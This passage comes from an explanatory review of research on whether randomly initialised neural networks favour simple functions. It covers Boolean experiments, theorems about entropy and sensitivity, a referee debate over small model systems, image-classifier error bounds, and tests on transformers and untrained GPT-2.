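n + 2^(n−1)/l + 1

units. For seven inputs and two layers this is 40, the width that Valle Pérez and colleagues used. For 128 inputs and two layers it is about 10^38. A smaller network might be enough, since nobody has shown that the formula gives the minimum, but the number of parameter settings still sets a limit. Even a trillion parameters of 16 bits each have too few settings to cover all the functions of 44 binary inputs.

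The claim about width can still hold for labels on a finite sample. A wide network can give 1,000 different photographs any of the 2^1000 possible two-class labellings, and the Gaussian process describes the probabilities of these labellings as the width goes to infinity. This supports extrapolating from a wide image classifier to an even wider one, but it doesn't connect either to the seven-input experiments.

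### Theorems for any number of inputs

Some results hold as the number of inputs grows and, unlike the general bound, prove that a bias exists. One is the 2019 theorem that, for a single threshold neuron with any number of inputs n, every number of 1s from 0 to 2^n − 1 is equally likely. This is because, once the sizes of the weights are fixed, there are 2^n equally likely patterns of signs, and for almost any choice of sizes each pattern gives a different number of 1s. The theorem therefore requires only that the distribution of weights be symmetric around zero.

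Mingard and colleagues extended the result to deep networks using entropy, which here measures how evenly a function's outputs divide between 0 and 1. A constant function has zero entropy. They proved that in infinitely wide ReLU networks without bias terms, adding a layer lowers the average entropy or leaves it unchanged. The inputs can be any fixed set of points, so the theorem covers photographs as well as binary strings. It also holds with bias terms if these are large enough or the network has enough layers.

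The theorem compares a network with a deeper one, but doesn't guarantee that the shallower network has low entropy. If the binary digits are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, a single neuron without a bias term always gives opposite answers to opposite inputs, so it maps half of all inputs to 1 and the preference for lopsided functions disappears. In the seven-input experiments, adding layers quickly restored the preference.

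Some very simple functions have high entropy. The function that copies the last input digit has the highest possible entropy, since half of its outputs are 1s. Mingard and colleagues found a further preference for simple functions among those with the same number of 1s. For a seven-input neuron, the seven most common functions with 64 1s in their 128 outputs were those that copy a single input digit. But they measured this with seven inputs, and the theorems don't show that it holds with more.

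A stronger preference for low entropy isn't always useful. In very deep ReLU networks, the two constant functions have nearly all the probability, but most standard image datasets have classes of similar size. Mingard and colleagues point to work suggesting that batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network, makes constant functions less likely. They suggest this could be one reason it improves performance on balanced datasets.

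Fink's *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* solves a related system exactly. Each unit in the machine computes a randomly chosen Boolean function of all k units in the layer below. With two inputs and one extra layer, the probability of the function that always gives 1 rises from about 6% to 17%. With more inputs and layers, the probability of any function other than the two constant ones approaches 2^(−I), where I is the number of bits needed to specify how many 1s the function has in its outputs and which of the functions with that many 1s it is. This resembles the result at weight scale 1. But in this machine the probability depends only on the number of 1s, so "exclusive or" is exactly as likely as copying one of the inputs. A bias of similar strength can therefore come entirely from the balance of 0s and 1s in a function's outputs.

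### How far must an input change?

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2019), study a different property: how many input digits must change before the network gives a different answer. They consider very wide ReLU networks with random Gaussian parameters and n binary inputs, where n is large. For any given input, the nearest one with a different answer is on average at least

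√(n / (2π ln n))

flips away. If someone instead flips digits at random, the number needed to change the answer grows in proportion to n. A rough calculation gives at least n/4, and simulations with two hidden layers suggest about n/3. For a function chosen uniformly from all Boolean functions, the corresponding numbers are one and two flips, however large n is.

The scaling follows from how little each digit affects the network's numerical output. Flipping one digit changes the output by about 2/√n of its typical size, or less. Random flips move the output both up and down, so the combined effect of h flips is about 2√(h/n) of the typical size. When h is about n/4, the combined change is as large as the typical output, which is enough to change its sign. Reaching the nearest input with a different answer takes fewer flips, because one can choose the most influential digits whose changes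 all move the output in the same direction. The largest of n random changes is about √(2 ln n) times the typical one, so about √(n/(8 ln n)) flips are enough, which is close to the result of the full proof.

The team measured the constant in front of √(n/ln n) in simulated networks and found 0.405, against a predicted 0.399. The formula gives the following distances:

| Binary inputs | Flips to the nearest different answer | As a share of all inputs | Random flips needed, at n/3 |
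|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.0 | 1.6% | 43 |
| 3,072 | 7.8 | 0.25% | 1,024 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 0.13% | 3,333 |
| 1,000,000 | 107 | 0.01% | 333,333 |

The theorem describes only large n, so for seven inputs its formula gives an impossible result of less than one flip. It does apply to networks that are too large for counting. The table also shows that random networks are robust to random changes in the input but much less robust to carefully chosen ones. As n grows, the distance to the nearest input with a different answer increases, but it becomes a smaller share of the input.

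This result concerns smoothness, the tendency of similar inputs to get the same answer. Smoothness and short descriptions often go together, but either can occur without the other. Parity has a very short description, yet flipping any one input bit changes its answer, so De Palma and colleagues conclude that its probability is exponentially small in n.

They also write that every function with this kind of robustness has a low Kolmogorov complexity, but it is low only compared with that of a typical function. For example, a function of 3,072 inputs could give 0 everywhere except on some isolated strings, where it could give either output. There is room for about 10^899 such strings with a typical input still more than eight flips from any of them. Describing the function could then take about 10^899 bits, which is far fewer than the roughly 10^925 a typical function needs but is still not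 a short description. The theorem is therefore good evidence that large random networks are smooth, and weaker evidence that they favour functions with short descriptions.

The distance also depends on the activation function. With tanh, it still grows as √(n/ln n), but the constant factor can shrink exponentially with the number of layers. In a deep tanh network with a large weight scale, a few flips might therefore be enough to change the output even when n is large.

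### The argument from model systems

Mingard and colleagues defend generalizing from small networks to large ones partly as a scientific method. The referees of their 2025 *Nature Communications* paper disagreed about whether this was valid, and the journal published the reports and replies in a *Peer Review File*.

Referee 2 called the small network "extremely unrealistic" and said that nobody uses such a design in practice. The referee also thought the paper's image tests were too weak to support its claims, and proposed narrowing the title to the question of whether ten-layer networks of width 40 show the bias on seven Boolean variables. The authors replied that their network, though small by engineering standards, could still fit the training data with a vast number of functions, most of which generalise badly, and that this was the problem they wanted to explain.

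They compared their approach to the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of arrows that point up or down, with neighbouring arrows tending to line up. Real magnets are far more complicated, but the model explains how many small magnetic units can produce a magnet. They argued that a small network can likewise show why networks with too many parameters don't simply memorise.

The defence depends on separating two questions. The authors' "first-order" question is why networks with so much capacity generalise at all, and their "second-order" question is why some generalise better than others. They accepted that research on the second-order question may need large networks, but maintained that research on the first-order question doesn't, since it arises for every network with excess capacity.

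Referee 2 didn't change position. Referee 3 liked the use of a small, controllable problem and asked the authors to give their larger experiments more prominence. Referee 4, who joined later, found the Boolean analysis sound but doubted that the first-order question was still open, because existing theory could already predict the error of infinitely wide networks from how well the target matched the patterns they learn most easily. The authors answered that such calculations show how a network and a task have to match, but not why they so often do. After further revisions, Referee 4 recommended publication. The title eventually changed from a question in the preprint to a statement, which was not the change Referee 2 had wanted.

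Referee 2's complaint about realism isn't decisive by itself, because the Ising model is unrealistic too. But physicists have more reason to trust that model than its resemblance to real magnets. The renormalisation group is a theory of what happens when one repeatedly replaces small blocks of a material with their averages. Near the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, most details matter less at each step. A few continue to matter, such as the number of dimensions and whether the arrows can point in two directions or in any direction. The theory therefore predicts which materials the Ising model will describe, and for which of their properties.

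As a neural network's layers get wider, the exact shape of the distribution of individual weights stops mattering, and only its spread remains in the Gaussian process. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) extends this result to finite networks by adding corrections in powers of 1/width, producing increasingly complex approximations. This theory of wide networks is the closest match to the theory behind the Ising model, though only a partial one. It explains why certain details drop out as width grows and provides a way to calculate the network's behavior at widths where they still matter.

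Adding layers, by contrast, makes some details more important. In their reply to Referee 4, Mingard and colleagues explained that for tanh networks of infinite depth, the chaotic regime begins at a weight scale of 1. With ten layers the change is gradual, and P(K) departs noticeably from flat only at a scale of about 1.5. In a deeper network, this departure would occur closer to 1. A weight scale that preserves the simplicity bias in a ten-layer network might therefore destroy it in a much deeper one. Someone who tested only the shallower network could wrongly conclude that the weight scale could be ignored.

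Fink conjectures that the effect of depth comes from a general mechanism, in which repeatedly applying rules that lose information produces a bias towards simple outputs. If so, this mechanism could explain why such different systems show similar biases. But the exact solution covers machines whose units compute random Boolean functions, and in those machines constant functions eventually predominate as depth increases.

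No comparable theory covers the change from seven inputs to thousands, or from binary strings to photographs and text. De Palma and colleagues show how smoothness changes with the number of inputs, but nobody has derived a large network's prior from a small one's. The Ising analogy is therefore a good reason to study small networks, but it gives much weaker support for assuming that their results hold for larger ones.

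Even if the analogy holds, it covers only the first-order question. In the published paper, Mingard and colleagues write that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that training adds, though the simplicity bias present before training may also play an important part. They also responded to the criticism of scale partly with an experiment, adding a network with 128 binary inputs during the review.

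## Does the pattern appear with more binary inputs and with images?

Mingard and colleagues and Valle Pérez and colleagues ran several larger tests, including the one on a network with 128 binary inputs. None of these tests repeated the seven-input measurement in full. In some, the researchers estimated the prior on a small sample of images. In others, they trained networks and looked for behaviour that a simplicity bias would produce.

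| Inputs | Network | Random draws | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 binary digits | 10 hidden layers of 256 tanh units | None | Error after training |
| 10 MNIST images | 2 hidden layers of 784 ReLU units | 10^7 | Frequency of each labelling |
| 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | 4-layer convolutional network | 250 | Estimated probability of each labelling, and CSR |
| 10,000 images from each of three datasets | 4-layer convolutional network, and a fully connected network with one hidden layer | None | Estimated probability of the correct labels |
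| 1,000 MNIST images | 2, 5 or 10 hidden layers of 200 tanh units | 20,000 per setting | P(K), with CSR as the complexity |

### A network with 128 binary inputs

In the supplement to their 2025 paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained the 128-input network on four target functions: a copy of the first input digit, the parity of the first three digits, the parity of all 128 digits, and a random function. They used training sets of 1,024, 4,096 or 16,384 randomly chosen inputs and measured the error on another 1,024. They had trained the seven-input network on half of all possible inputs, but even the largest training set here contains only about one in 10^34.

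At weight scales 1 and 2, the network learned the easiest target. At larger scales, it began to learn this target once it had enough examples. As the targets became more complex, the network could no longer learn them with this much data. In their reply to the referees, Mingard and colleagues say the smaller networks behaved similarly.

The similarity is in a consequence of the prior. The experiment did not measure the prior itself, because it used only trained networks and so gives no value for P(f) or P(K). It also had only four targets, while the seven-input experiments covered a range of complexities. Some of these targets reveal less than others about the network's bias. Failure on the random function is not evidence about the bias, because no learner can predict that function's unseen outputs. Success at copying one digit is weak evidence, because a single artificial neuron can represent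 that function.

Parity of all 128 digits is more informative because it has a very short description. A learner that considered only parities of subsets of the digits could identify the right one from about 130 examples by solving linear equations, but the network failed with up to 16,384. This failure counts against a general preference for short descriptions, and it fits the result of De Palma and colleagues that parity is extremely improbable in a large random network. But part of the difficulty may lie in SGD. Any 127 of the digits give no information about the parity of all 128, so small changes to the weights produce little improvement for SGD to follow.

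### Random networks on digits and photographs

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured a prior on images directly when they counted the labellings of ten MNIST images to check the Gaussian-process approximation. If all 1,024 labellings had been equally likely, each would have appeared about 9,800 times in the 10^7 draws, but they report that the frequencies were strongly biased. They did not measure the complexity of these labellings, and ten labels are too few for a compression measure to be very informative.

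Any network that gives similar outputs for similar images will have an uneven prior of this kind. As a simplified example, suppose the outputs for n images are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, equal variance and a correlation of 1/2 between every pair. The number of images in class 1 is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to n. With ten images, the labelling that puts them all in class 1 has probability 1/11, or about 9%. A particular labelling with five images in each class has probability 1/(11 × 252), or about 0.04%, because there are 252 equally likely ways to split the images five and five.

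With 1,000 images, the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.1% for putting them all in class 1 and about 4 × 10^(−303) for any particular even split. Probabilities can therefore span hundreds of orders of magnitude even if the only preference for short descriptions is the preference for lopsided labellings.

Valle Pérez and colleagues had 250 random convolutional networks label 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. They compared the estimated probability of each network's labelling with the labelling's CSR. The more probable labellings had a lower CSR, and the correlation was strong.

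Class balance could explain much of this correlation. A labelling that puts nearly all the photographs in one class is likely to have a high probability, as in the simplified case, and a network that produces it will often have few boundaries near the data. For the seven-input functions, Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that complexity still predicted the error when the numbers of 0s and 1s were equal. They report no such check for photographs, so the test doesn't show whether high probability would still go with few nearby boundaries among labellings with equal classes.

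### From prior probability to a guarantee about errors

Valle Pérez and colleagues also used the prior to calculate an upper limit on a network's error. The calculation uses only probabilities, so it doesn't require measuring complexity on images.

If a function is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs, the probability that it matches m randomly chosen training examples is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs matches 100 examples with a probability of about 0.00003. But if there are enough inaccurate functions, some will match by chance.

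A prior, fixed before anyone sees the data, limits this risk. Allow each function f a chance of at most δP(f) of matching the examples by luck, where δ is a small number such as 0.01. The prior probabilities add up to 1, so the total chance of a lucky match is at most δ. Setting e^(−εm) equal to δP(f) and solving for ε gives

ε ≤ [ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / m.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds for every function that fits the training data. For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the error is at most about 5% for a function with prior probability 10^(−20) and at most about 47% for one with prior probability 10^(−200).

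Since nobody can calculate P(f) for a function on images, the researchers used a version based on P(S), the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training set S. Statisticians call P(S) the marginal likelihood. The bound is

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

Here ε is the average error of a learner that chooses among the functions that fit the training data in proportion to their prior probability. The guarantee applies to a network trained with SGD only if SGD chooses functions in roughly the same way.

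The tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. Valle Pérez and colleagues turned each dataset into a two-class problem by labelling the first five classes 0 and the other five 1. They trained networks on 10,000 images until they classified every training image correctly, and estimated P(S) with the Gaussian process. The last column below comes from solving the bound for P(S), and the choice of δ hardly affects the values.

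| Network and dataset | Measured error | Bound | Approximate P(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.023 | 0.134 | 10^(−620) |
| Convolutional, fashion-MNIST | 0.071 | 0.175 | 10^(−830) |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.320 | 0.485 | 10^(−2,880) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.031 | 0.169 | 10^(−800) |
| Fully connected, fashion-MNIST | 0.070 | 0.188 | 10^(−900) |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 0.341 | 0.518 | 10^(−3,160) |
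| Uniform prior, any dataset | – | 0.50 | 10^(−3,010) |

The bounds are well above the measured errors but rank the datasets correctly. For MNIST, they are also far below the 0.50 a uniform prior would give. The convolutional network's prior gives the correct MNIST labels about 10^2,390 times the probability they would have if all labellings were equally likely. When the team replaced a growing share of the training labels with random ones, P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude, so the estimated prior clearly favours the real labels over partly random ones on these datasets. The bound rose along with the measured error.

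On CIFAR-10 the result is much weaker. The fully connected network's bound of 0.518 is slightly worse than the one from a uniform prior, so the estimated prior gives the correct labels less probability than coin tosses would. This can happen because a biased prior makes some labellings more probable by making others less probable. The two-class version of CIFAR-10 separates cars from trucks and cats from dogs, and a network that tends to give similar images the same label is unlikely to produce that labelling. The trained network was still right about 66% of the time. That is consistent with the bound, which is only an upper limit on the error, but the bound can't explain the network's success.

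The bounds also depend on the weight scale assumed in the Gaussian process. Valle Pérez and colleagues used 1 for the convolutional network and 10 for the fully connected one. With a value of 1 for the fully connected network, the bound wrongly made MNIST look harder than fashion-MNIST. They also measured the variance of the trained weights at about a tenth of the values they had used. Using the measured variance raised every bound above 0.5. They suggest that SGD may favour better solutions than the prior alone would, but note that the variance of the trained weights need not be the right one for the prior.

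In a much larger later study, *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) ran more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures on five image datasets. The architectures included ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2, which are much closer to networks in practical use. The bound tracked how the error changed with the dataset, the architecture and the size of the training set. It also reflected smaller design choices, such as whether a convolutional network summarises neighbouring values by their average or their maximum, but it couldn't reflect differences in width or training method.

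This is the broadest evidence that priors calculated for random networks are informative about image classifiers. However, it concerns how well the prior matches the labels, and the derivation of the bound does not require the favoured functions to be simple. A prior that favoured complicated functions would give equally good bounds on data whose labels were complicated in the same way. The success of the bound therefore supports the view that the prior matters for generalisation, but showing that the prior favours simple functions on images requires a separate measure of simplicity.

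### Changing the weight scale on images

Mingard and colleagues repeated their weight-scale experiment on images with fully connected tanh networks of width 200. They trained networks with different numbers of layers on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using ordinary SGD and stopping when the network classified every training image correctly. On both datasets, the error on new images rose as they increased the weight scale or added layers. Both changes push a tanh network further into the chaotic regime. In the supplement, they report that the results held when they changed the learning rate, batch size and layer width.

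The team also measured the prior of untrained networks, though only on MNIST. They drew 20,000 sets of parameters for each combination of depth (2, 5 or 10 layers) and weight scale (1, 2, 4 or 8), and measured the CSR of each random network on 1,000 images. Raising the weight scale made a high CSR much more probable. As with seven inputs, the networks whose prior made complex functions more probable also generalised worse.

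To vary the complexity of the target, the researchers replaced varying shares of the training labels, from 5% to 80%, with random ones. At each level, they trained 1,000 networks on 1,000 MNIST images, then measured the error and the CSR on another 1,000 images. With the original labels, the networks with the stronger bias did significantly better. Their advantage shrank as the share of random labels grew, as it had for complex Boolean targets.

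Randomising labels makes the target harder in two ways. The list of labels becomes much less compressible, since random labels for 500 images in a ten-class problem take about 1,660 bits to describe. Digits that look almost the same also get different classes, so the network has to put more boundaries between them. The experiment can't show which change reduces the advantage.

A similar problem affects the measurement of the prior. A higher weight scale drives similar inputs apart, so it should raise CSR almost by definition. The seven-input experiment was more informative because it used LZ complexity, which depends on patterns in the whole list of outputs and does not directly measure sensitivity.

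The image experiments also lack the prediction that made the Boolean evidence persuasive. With seven inputs, Mingard and colleagues could predict the complexities of trained networks from P(K) and a likelihood term that measures fit to the target. On images they were "unable to directly calculate the likelihoods because these systems are too big", so they rely on the strong similarity between the image and Boolean results.

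The difficulty comes from the size of the search. To calculate the likelihood term for a seven-input target, the team examined all of the roughly 276 million functions that differed from it in at most five of its 128 outputs. For 1,000 images in ten classes, changing exactly five labels gives about 5 × 10^17 possible labellings. Even a complete search would not be enough, because the labels alone don't determine CSR.

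Without that prediction, the weight scale's other effects on training, rather than the prior, could explain why it affected the error on new images. The Boolean results make an effect through the prior plausible, but the image experiments don't establish it on their own.

### How strong is the bias on images?

With seven inputs, good generalisation on simple targets depended on P(f) falling about as fast as 2^(−K). None of the image tests measures how fast P(f) falls as K increases.

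To measure it, researchers would need a complexity measure in bits and an estimate of how many functions have each complexity. CSR provides neither. It is a share between 0 and 1 on an arbitrary scale. Squaring CSR would keep the functions in the same order but change the shape of P(K), so a distribution that is flat on one scale would not be flat on the other. The direction in which P(K) moves as the weight scale rises is still meaningful.

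Dingle and colleagues' formula for converting a proxy into bits makes sense for CSR only if CSR rises in proportion to description length, which the image experiments did not test. For two-class labellings of 1,000 photographs, the formula divides 1,000 bits by the highest possible CSR, which is 1. An increase of 0.1 in CSR would then lower the upper limit on the probability by a factor of 2^100.

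The image tests therefore can't show whether an ordinary image classifier has a bias as strong as the one seen at weight scale 1 or a weaker one. Either bias would make smooth functions more probable than they are under a uniform prior.

### Larger image models

MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are tiny by current standards. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, while many image models take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, from June 2026, still cites Valle Pérez and colleagues as evidence for a simplicity-biased prior, along with a 2024 study of random networks by Teney and colleagues. Recent work on larger image models has mostly examined networks after training.

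In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) studied CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images with text. They note that researchers had applied existing measures of simplicity bias mainly to small networks and had not validated them on large ones. Many of these measures track how much the output changes as the input changes, and Chang and colleagues show that such a measure can rate a simple function as complex because its outputs are large. For example, a steep straight line can change as much over a short distance as a curve with many small ripples. CSR avoids this particular problem because multiplying all of a network's outputs by the same positive number doesn't change its predicted classes.

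Their alternative compares a model's sensitivity to coarse and fine detail. They use a Fourier transform to split images into low, middle and high frequencies. Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness and colour, and high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges. They then gradually blend one frequency band from one image into another image, leaving the other bands unchanged, and record how much the model's scores change. They measure simplicity bias as the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency sensitivity.

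The researchers tested the measure by altering trained models in ways that should make their functions smoother. In a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50, they replaced the ReLUs with increasingly rounded versions. The ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while an earlier measure stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. In a version built on a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them as a sequence, they scaled down the weights of the normalisation layers, and the ratio rose from 2.64 to 3.31. In a third model, built on ResNet-101, the ratio also rose overall but dipped along the way.

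These experiments show that researchers can adjust and measure a form of simplicity in image models of practical size. But the models were pretrained on a very large collection of images, so the ratios reflect their training as well as their architecture. Like CSR, the measure also concerns smoothness rather than description length. A function that responds only to low frequencies could still need a long description if it divided blurred images into classes irregularly.

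*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) examines the simplicity of images rather than of functions. It looks at how models rank the images in CIFAR-10 by density, which is roughly how probable each image is under the model. The rankings largely agreed with independent measures of simplicity, such as how well an image compresses in the JPEG format. With a measure based on how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.73. The tendency to assign higher density to simpler images may be related to simplicity bias, but it gives no estimate of P(f), because even a very complicated function can show it.

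## Do transformers and other modern architectures show the bias before training?

The networks in the Boolean experiments were plain stacks of layers. Language models and many image models are transformers, which have additional parts. Attention gives each position in a sequence a weighted average of information from other positions. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard mean and spread. Many recent models also use gating, which multiplies one internal signal by another. Any of these parts could strengthen or weaken a simplicity bias.

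### Which parts make a random network simpler?

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested such parts in small networks with two inputs, so that each network's function could be shown as an image. They chose the weights and biases at random, evaluated the network at every point of a 64 × 64 grid, and treated the 4,096 outputs as pixel brightnesses.

They measured the complexity of each picture in three ways. The first uses a Fourier transform, which writes the picture as a sum of waves. The score is the average frequency of the waves, weighted by their strength:

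C = Σ |strength of wave k| × (frequency of k) / Σ |strength of wave k|.

The first measure averages the frequencies in a function, weighted by their strength, so a wave of frequency 2 combined with one of frequency 10 at a third of the strength scores (3 × 2 + 1 × 10)/4 = 4. The second measure averages the orders of polynomials in the same way. For the third, the team rounded the outputs to ten levels, read the grid column by column, and counted the entries in the dictionary that an LZ compression algorithm builds. The three scores correlated closely.

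| Part or setting | Effect on random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low complexity at every depth and weight scale tested |
| Smoother relatives of ReLU, such as GELU | Low complexity, rising slightly with depth and weight scale |
| Tanh, sine and Gaussian activations | Complexity rises steeply with depth and weight scale |
| Layer normalisation | Removes the effect of weight scale |
| Residual connections | Keep complexity near its lowest level at any depth |
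| Gating | Raises complexity, even with ReLU |
| Width, and the size of the biases | No effect |

Some of these effects have simple explanations. Doubling all the inputs to a ReLU doubles its output, so larger weights stretch the function without adding wiggles. With tanh, larger weights push most signals onto the flat ends of the curve and make the transitions between them sharper. Layer normalisation divides out the scale of the signals before they reach the activation function. Residual connections let the input bypass the stacked activations that would otherwise build up complexity.

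The tanh results agree with those of Mingard and colleagues, who weakened the simplicity bias of deep tanh networks by raising the weight scale. The table suggests that weakening the bias this way would be much harder in a transformer, which usually combines an activation function similar to ReLU with layer normalisation and residual connections.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no frequency bias. It has one hidden layer of sine units, each with fixed input weights that set its frequency. Training adjusts only the strength and phase of each wave. With random parameters, all frequencies are equally strong on average, and the network's output looks like white noise. SGD can train this network, but in a test on a photograph, the network fit the training pixels perfectly while its predictions for the other pixels were essentially random.

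Virtually all of the random ReLU networks had low complexity, whereas almost every grid chosen uniformly from the 10^4096 possible grids of ten levels would be incompressible. This contrast is weaker evidence of a simplicity bias than it seems, because neighbouring grid points are only about 0.03 apart, and any function that changes slowly over that distance will produce long runs of equal values. The differences between architectures are better evidence, because every network was evaluated on the same grid.

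The method doesn't extend to large inputs, because a grid with 64 values per input dimension would need 64^3,072 points for a CIFAR-10 image. For transformers, researchers have therefore used binary strings or generated text.

### Random transformers on binary strings

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared random transformers with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a memory. Most of the recurrent networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which control the memory with gates. Each network read a string of bits and output one bit, so it computed a Boolean function.

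Their main measure was sensitivity, the probability that flipping one random digit of a random input changes the answer. It is 0 for a constant function, 1/n for a function that copies one of n digits, and 1 for parity. Unlike most complexity measures on large inputs, sensitivity has a known distribution for uniformly chosen functions. With 20 digits, it averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of only about 0.00015, so a network with sensitivity well below 0.5 computes a function that is very rare among uniformly chosen functions.

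With every weight drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, the transformers clustered near zero sensitivity. The LSTMs were much more sensitive, though still less so than uniformly chosen functions. With Xavier initialisation, a common method that uses smaller weights in wider networks, both architectures had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was only somewhat lower. The large gap therefore depends on weights far larger than those people normally use to start training.

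Two explanations for the gap may both be right. One, based on the table of parts, is that LSTMs use tanh and gates. The other, suggested by Bhattamishra and colleagues, is that with such large weights, each attention step in a transformer focuses almost entirely on a single position. Theoretical work shows that transformers of this kind can compute only functions of low average sensitivity.

The team came closest to the original experiment when they drew 200,000 random models with seven binary inputs. They measured the size of the smallest logical expression, the balance of 0s and 1s, CSR and sensitivity, and found that sensitivity correlated with the other three. They did not use LZ complexity or estimate P(f) for individual functions, so their results do not directly show whether P(f) falls as steeply as Valle Pérez and colleagues found.

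Most of the sensitivity tests used strings of 20 digits, and some used up to 200. The transformers became less sensitive as the strings grew longer, whereas the LSTMs remained highly sensitive even at 200 digits. The transformers' sensitivity decreased with width and increased with depth, but even 12-layer transformers were far more skewed towards low sensitivity than one-layer LSTMs.

The team counted how often random networks computed one function, parity. Among 10 million random LSTMs with five binary inputs, about 1 in 30,000 did, over 60,000 times the rate for uniformly chosen functions. None of 10 million random transformers did. Parity has a short description, so on this function the LSTMs were more biased toward a simple rule, although the transformers were more biased toward smooth functions.

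*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proved that this preference for smoothness becomes extreme on long strings. Attention averages over all N positions, so one digit typically contributes only about 1/N to the final output. Layer normalisation can magnify that contribution by dividing by a small spread, but most implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which limits the magnification. With this limit, the effect of flipping a digit shrinks towards zero as the string grows.

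In the proof, an answer counts only if the network's output is above a fixed positive margin or below its negative. A single bit flip that changes one valid answer to the other must therefore move the output across the gap between these two values. On long enough strings, no single flip can do this, so a given transformer can compute only constant functions by this standard. Without the margin, the sign of the output may still vary.

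Without the small constant, layer normalisation can magnify a change without limit, but the parameters that make it do so occupy little of the parameter space. Kövér and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, a random transformer with L layers of width D has at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings whose answer no single flip can change, for all sufficiently large N. A uniformly chosen function has only one such string on average, and about 37% of such functions have none.

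The theorem rules out parity and also the function that copies the first digit. Copying the first digit is among the simplest functions there are, but flipping that digit always changes the answer, so a random transformer has zero probability of computing the function on sufficiently long strings. The theorem does not rule out majority, which reports whether a string has more 1s than 0s, because most strings have a large enough imbalance that flipping one digit doesn't change the answer. The bias is therefore towards functions that are insensitive to small changes in the input, and against some functions with very short descriptions.

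The threshold for "sufficiently large" can be high. With 12 layers of width 768, the size of a small language model, the exponent is about 27. N^27 exceeds 2^N, the total number of strings, until N passes 200, so the guarantee can't apply to shorter strings. At moderate lengths, transformers do learn to copy the first digit. But Kövér and colleagues also measured finite random transformers, and the sensitivities were heavily skewed towards zero under all four ways of drawing the weights.

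### What do untrained language models generate?

Generating text with a language model means repeatedly choosing a next token using the model's probabilities and appending it to the input. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) used this process to look for simplicity bias in an untrained version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

Their first experiment works like the original counting experiment, with sequences in place of functions:

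1. Draw random initial weights for a GPT-2 model.
2. Let two tokens stand for 0 and 1, and generate one sequence of ten symbols.
3. Repeat this until there are a million sequences, and count how often each of the 1,024 possible sequences appears.
4. Score each sequence by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. The sequence 0000000000 scores 1 and 0101010101 scores 2.

The average probability of a sequence fell roughly exponentially as its score rose, for all three sizes of GPT-2 that the team tested. If all sequences were equally likely, each would have appeared about 977 times. The team also used the frequencies to predict the next symbol from the ones before it. These predictions were better than chance on low-scoring sequences and, as the no-free-lunch theorems require, worse than chance on some others.

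The simplicity bias was tiny in longer sequences. Goldblum and colleagues generated 100,000 sequences of length 100 from untrained models and compared them with uniformly random ones. The average complexity was 98.36 for the uniform sequences and 98.00 for those from the smallest GPT-2. The difference is easy to detect statistically with so many samples, but it is only about a third of a symbol.

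The test evidently used the same score as the first experiment, the length of the shortest repeating block, because the uniform figure matches the average of about 98.36 symbols for random binary strings of length 100. A block of 99 symbols is enough whenever the last symbol equals the first, so the score for nearly random strings depends mainly on whether the ends match. A network that picked one symbol two thirds of the time, regardless of earlier symbols, would produce matching ends with probability 5/9 instead of 1/2. A mild preference for one symbol could therefore account for the whole difference.

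Teney and colleagues used the full vocabulary. For each sequence, they drew new random weights for a GPT-2 model with 12 blocks. Each block contains an attention step and a feedforward step, which applies an activation function at every position separately. They gave the model one random token and generated 100 more by greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token. Then they computed the LZ complexity of the list of token numbers and averaged it over 1,000 sequences.

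The standard model produced relatively simple sequences. Replacing its GELU activation with ReLU made them simpler, while tanh, sine or SELU (a relative of ReLU with larger negative outputs) made them more complex. Raising the scale in the layer normalisation also increased complexity. Adding blocks magnified the differences between activations. The pattern resembled that of the small networks, and Teney and colleagues concluded that transformers inherit the bias from their building blocks. They could not explain some irregularities in the curves for SELU, tanh and sine.

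### How much of this is repetition?

Both experiments mainly detect repetition. Goldblum and colleagues define complexity by the length of a repeating block. With the full vocabulary, token numbers are arbitrary labels, and LZ compression saves space only where tokens recur. The sequence 1, 2, 3, …, 100 would therefore score as just as complex as 100 unrelated tokens, even though it follows an obvious rule. Teney and colleagues expect a simple function to generate many repetitions, and Goldblum and colleagues present repetition as one example of a broader preference for low Kolmogorov complexity. But if some narrow feature of GPT-2 causes the repetition, there may be no broader preference.

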